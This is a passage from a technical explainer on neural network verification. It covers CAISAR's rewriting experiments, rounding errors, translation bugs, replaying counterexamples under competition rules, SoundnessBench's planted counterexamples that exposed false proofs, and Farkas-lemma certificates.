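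PyRAT's answers never contradicted each other, but it lost four of its six proofs after the rewriting. The other two took longer, 11 seconds instead of 8 and 38 instead of 19. Alberti and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of the added nodes. Lost precision is an unlikely cause, since normalisation is affine and PyRAT's zonotopes handle affine maps exactly. The change of units may also have contributed. A tool that always splits the longest side of the input box would keep splitting the distance, which covers tens of thousands of feet, rather than the angles, which cover about six radians.

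nnenum coped much better. All seven of its remaining answers matched the originals, and most took only a second or so longer. The three crashes came from a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files. Plain Marabou failed on all ten, as expected, because it doesn't support the `Concat` node that CAISAR adds.

maraboupy did not give a single correct answer on the rewritten queries. It reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5, 9 and 10, all of which nnenum proved in both versions. It even reported one for the normalised version of property 10, which plain Marabou proved. The rewriting therefore can't be the whole explanation. During those runs maraboupy warned of degraded floating-point accuracy. Alberti and colleagues also point out that CAISAR writes its numbers in double precision, while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision. They reported the inconsistency between the two versions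 of Marabou to its developers.

A simpler rewriting, which merges the normalisation into the network's first layer, might have avoided much of the trouble. It gives a network of the original size, without a `Concat` node or any operations on single numbers. The experiment doesn't include this version.

### A support vector machine written as a network

CAISAR can also rewrite other kinds of model, such as support vector machines. A support vector machine classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples, called support vectors. With ten classes, it compares each of the 45 pairs of classes and outputs the class that wins most often.

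Written as a network, the model has three stages. The first multiplies the input by the support vectors and may apply a nonlinear function. The second computes a score for each pair of classes and checks its sign. The third counts how many pairs each class wins. Alberti and colleagues used a linear model for handwritten digits, so everything before the sign check is affine. The sign check is discontinuous, so the verifier has to support it.

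PyRAT and SAVer, a tool made for support vector machines, both checked ten images for local robustness and found eight robust and two not. SAVer took 35 to 53 milliseconds per image, while PyRAT took 18.6 to 22 seconds, between 350 and 546 times as long. PyRAT's times hardly vary from image to image, which suggests that a large part is fixed overhead, such as loading the model. SAVer remains the better choice for this property, but it can't check any other kind.

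### Two properties of several networks

The CAISAR experiments also include the two specifications for pairs of networks. In one, the networks are in series, the input may change by up to $0.01$, and the second network must always predict a given class. nnenum and PyRAT timed out after one hour. maraboupy returned "invalid", which Alberti and colleagues take to mean that it probably found a counterexample.

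That is weak evidence, since maraboupy reported false counterexamples on ACAS Xu. Running both networks on the reported input would settle the matter, but the paper does not mention doing this.

Every tool timed out on the other specification, which compares the outputs of two networks. CAISAR can turn both specifications into queries that existing tools accept, but no tool proved either one in the experiments.

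### Rounding

A rewriting that is exact for real numbers can be inexact on a computer, which rounds its results. In single precision, the formula $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ can be badly wrong. For example, if $a=1$ and $b=-100{,}000{,}000$, then $a-b$ is $100{,}000{,}001$. Single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds $a-b$ to $100{,}000{,}000$. Adding $b$ gives 0, although the maximum is 1.

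The numbers inside a typical network are much closer in size, so the errors are far smaller, but they still matter when a property holds or fails by a tiny margin. The order of additions can change the last digits of a result, so a graphics processor and an ordinary processor may give different results for the same network.

Rounding the constants in a specification can also cause small differences. CAISAR's specification for ACAS Xu scales the output by $373.94992$, which rounds to about $373.94992000000002$ in double precision and about $373.94992065$ in single precision. A property whose limit falls between the two scaled outputs could hold with one constant and fail with the other.

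A verifier also rounds its own calculations, so an upper bound can come out slightly too low. To prevent this, a tool can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers claim it is floating-point sound when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Users can allow for rounding error in the deployed network by proving a stricter bound than they need. If the requirement is $y<2.5$, a proof of $y<2.499$ leaves room for an error of $0.001$. They still need a reason to believe that the error is no larger than that.

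### Mistakes in translation

Ordinary software bugs are a bigger danger than rounding. Every rewritten problem passes through several programs, and any of them can misread it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages.

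Users also make mistakes, such as writing the requirement itself in a VNN-LIB file, which should describe a violation. Writing `(<= Y_0 2.5)` for the requirement $y<2.5$ makes every input of the two-neuron example a counterexample.

The solver's answer also has to be translated back to the original problem. Agate combines the network and the whole condition into a single network, whereas DNNF would create several queries. Agate's invalid counterexamples in the 2026 competition came from the code that processes counterexamples after the solver finds them.

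A quick test that catches many errors of this kind is to run the original and rewritten networks on a few thousand random inputs and compare the outputs. It would expose the clipping formula with swapped limits, for instance, because that formula returns the same number for every input. The verifier ACT, another entrant, does something similar. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. Such tests can miss an error that affects only rare inputs.

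### Replaying counterexamples

If the rewriting changed the inputs, the user must convert a counterexample back before running the original network on it. DNNF, for example, scales every input to between 0 and 1, so a reported value $z$ corresponds to the original value $x=l+(u-l)z$, where $l$ and $u$ are the original limits. In a query with several runs, the input network turns the reported point into one input for each run.

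The replay has to use the system the user cares about. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, for instance, the counterexamples come from a network trained on a system's data, so only a test on the system itself can show that they are real.

Rounding complicates even this check. In the two-neuron example, $y$ never exceeds 2, so no input satisfies `(>= Y_0 2.00005)`. But if a checker tolerates errors of up to $0.0001$, the input $(1,1)$ passes as a counterexample, because its output of 2 is only $0.00005$ too low. The input $(1.00005,\,1)$ also passes, because it gives $2.0001$ and lies only slightly outside the box. One tool could therefore prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and the checker would accept both answers.

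Earlier editions of the competition had this problem, and Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 rules reduced it. The input must now satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on an ordinary processor in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. They ignore any outputs the tool reports, because some tools left them out or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's. If the computed output satisfies the condition exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claimed proof. If the output misses by at most $0.0001$, the tool gets full points, but the result doesn't count against other tools.

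Under these rules $(1.00005,\,1)$ fails, while $(1,1)$ earns points without contradicting the proof. Because the limits are exact, rounding can also invalidate a counterexample. Single precision stores $0.1$ as about $0.1000000015$, so a counterexample at the edge of a box that ends at $0.1$ may fall just outside it. A tool can avoid this by rounding towards the inside of the box.

The new rules make the verdicts reproducible, but the verdicts still depend on the software. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, ONNX Runtime rounds too, so another program could reach a different verdict on a counterexample very close to the limit.

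### When several verifiers agree

Replay doesn't help check proofs. The simplest way to check a proof is to run a second verifier, which CAISAR makes easy because it sends one specification to many tools. On ACAS Xu, the disagreement between nnenum and maraboupy showed that something was wrong.

Agreement between tools is less informative when they share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple have all used auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, so one bug in that library can lead all three to the same false proof.

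Often there is also nothing to compare a verifier's answer with. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a vision-transformer benchmark from the 2023 competition for which no participant found a counterexample. Marabou reported that it had proved every property, but these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

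SoundnessBench deals with this by hiding counterexamples in the networks. Zhou and colleagues pick random inputs with random labels and choose a nearby point for half of them. They train the network to misclassify each chosen point by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attack the network much harder, using several methods, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and keep only the counterexamples that these attacks miss. Inputs without a planted counterexample stay in the benchmark so developers can't assume every property is false.

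The result is 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Any proof for one of these 206 cases is false. Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting each, PyRAT, and the Marabou versions from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. These are all the networks with false proofs:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, changes up to 0.2 | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 |
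| Average pooling, changes up to 0.5 | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9 or 6, NeuralSAT 9 or 3, depending on the splitting |
| Tanh | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 |
| Vision transformer, one channel | 10 | Marabou 2023: 9 |
| Vision transformer, three channels | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 |

The false proofs for average pooling came from auto_LiRPA. Its rule assumed that the pooling window moves by exactly its own width, so that windows never overlap or leave gaps. When a network broke this assumption, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. Nobody has identified the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

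Even with a single tool, checking a second encoding of the same problem provides a partly independent check. This could have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA. Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights, so a user could have replaced the pooling layer with a convolution and run the query again. The library would then have used its rule for convolution instead of its faulty rule for average pooling.

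PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supports the vision transformers. Having no false proofs is also weaker evidence of reliability for a tool that proves fewer properties. On the networks with one convolution, PyRAT proved 25% of the properties that had no planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%.

The competition has adopted a version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 every instance had a counterexample, and the benchmark's description included this fact. This makes false proofs easy to count, but a developer could program a tool never to report a proof on that benchmark. The mix of instances in the original version prevents this.

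### Proofs that another program can check

Instead of testing the verifier, a user can ask it for evidence. Gokavarapu describes certificates for this purpose, which are lists of numbers that a small, separate program can check. They rest on Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. A system $Av\le b$ has no solution exactly when there are multipliers $\mu\ge0$ with

$$\mu^\top A=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu^\top b<0 .$$

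One direction is easy to see. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding them all up gives $0\le\mu^\top b$, which contradicts $\mu^\top b<0$.

The proof that $y<2.5$ in the two-neuron example had three cases. In each of them, the certificate has to show that $y\ge2.5$ is impossible:

| Case | Inequalities and their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1\le0$ | $x_1\le1$ (½), $-x_2\le1$ (½), $-\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2\le-1.5$ (1) | $0\le-0.5$ |
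| $z_1\ge0,\ z_2\ge0$ | $x_1\le1$ (2), $-2x_1\le-2.5$ (1) | $0\le-0.5$ |
| $z_1\ge0,\ z_2\le0$ | $x_1\le1$ (1), $x_2\le1$ (1), $-x_1-x_2\le-2.5$ (1) | $0\le-0.5$ |

The last inequality in each row combines $y\ge2.5$ with the formula or bound for $y$ in that case. The first row uses the triangle bound $y\le(x_1-x_2)/2+1$, which is valid only if $z_2$ lies between $-2$ and $2$. These limits need their own certificate. Adding $x_1\le1$ and $-x_2\le1$ gives the upper limit, $x_1-x_2\le2$, and the lower limit is derived the same way. The checker must also confirm that the three cases cover the whole box.

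This takes only multiplication, addition and comparison, which the checker can do with exact fractions. The verifier that found the multipliers may use floating-point numbers or contain bugs, because a wrong certificate fails the check. Rounded multipliers need correcting. If the second row's multiplier is $1.999$ instead of 2, the sum is $-0.001x_1\le-0.501$, whose left side is no longer zero. Adding $0.001$ times $x_1\le1$ restores $0\le-0.5$.

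Gokavarapu proves that a certificate for a system with $d$ variables never needs more than $d+1$ nonzero multipliers. The rows above have two variables and use at most three nonzero multipliers. But in a deep network, every neuron adds variables, and branch and bound needs a certificate for every case it closes, so a complete proof can become very long.

Some verifiers already produce checkable proofs. Zhou and colleagues cite 2022 work by Isac and co-authors, but note that such methods are tied to one verifier and can't check results from others.

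A certificate also doesn't establish that the inequalities correctly represent the original problem. If a tool misreads the step size of a pooling layer, it produces inequalities for a different network, and a certificate for those can still be valid. To rule this out, the checker has to derive the inequalities from the original ONNX and VNN-LIB files, or someone has to prove the translation correct. Even then, the result holds for exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations.
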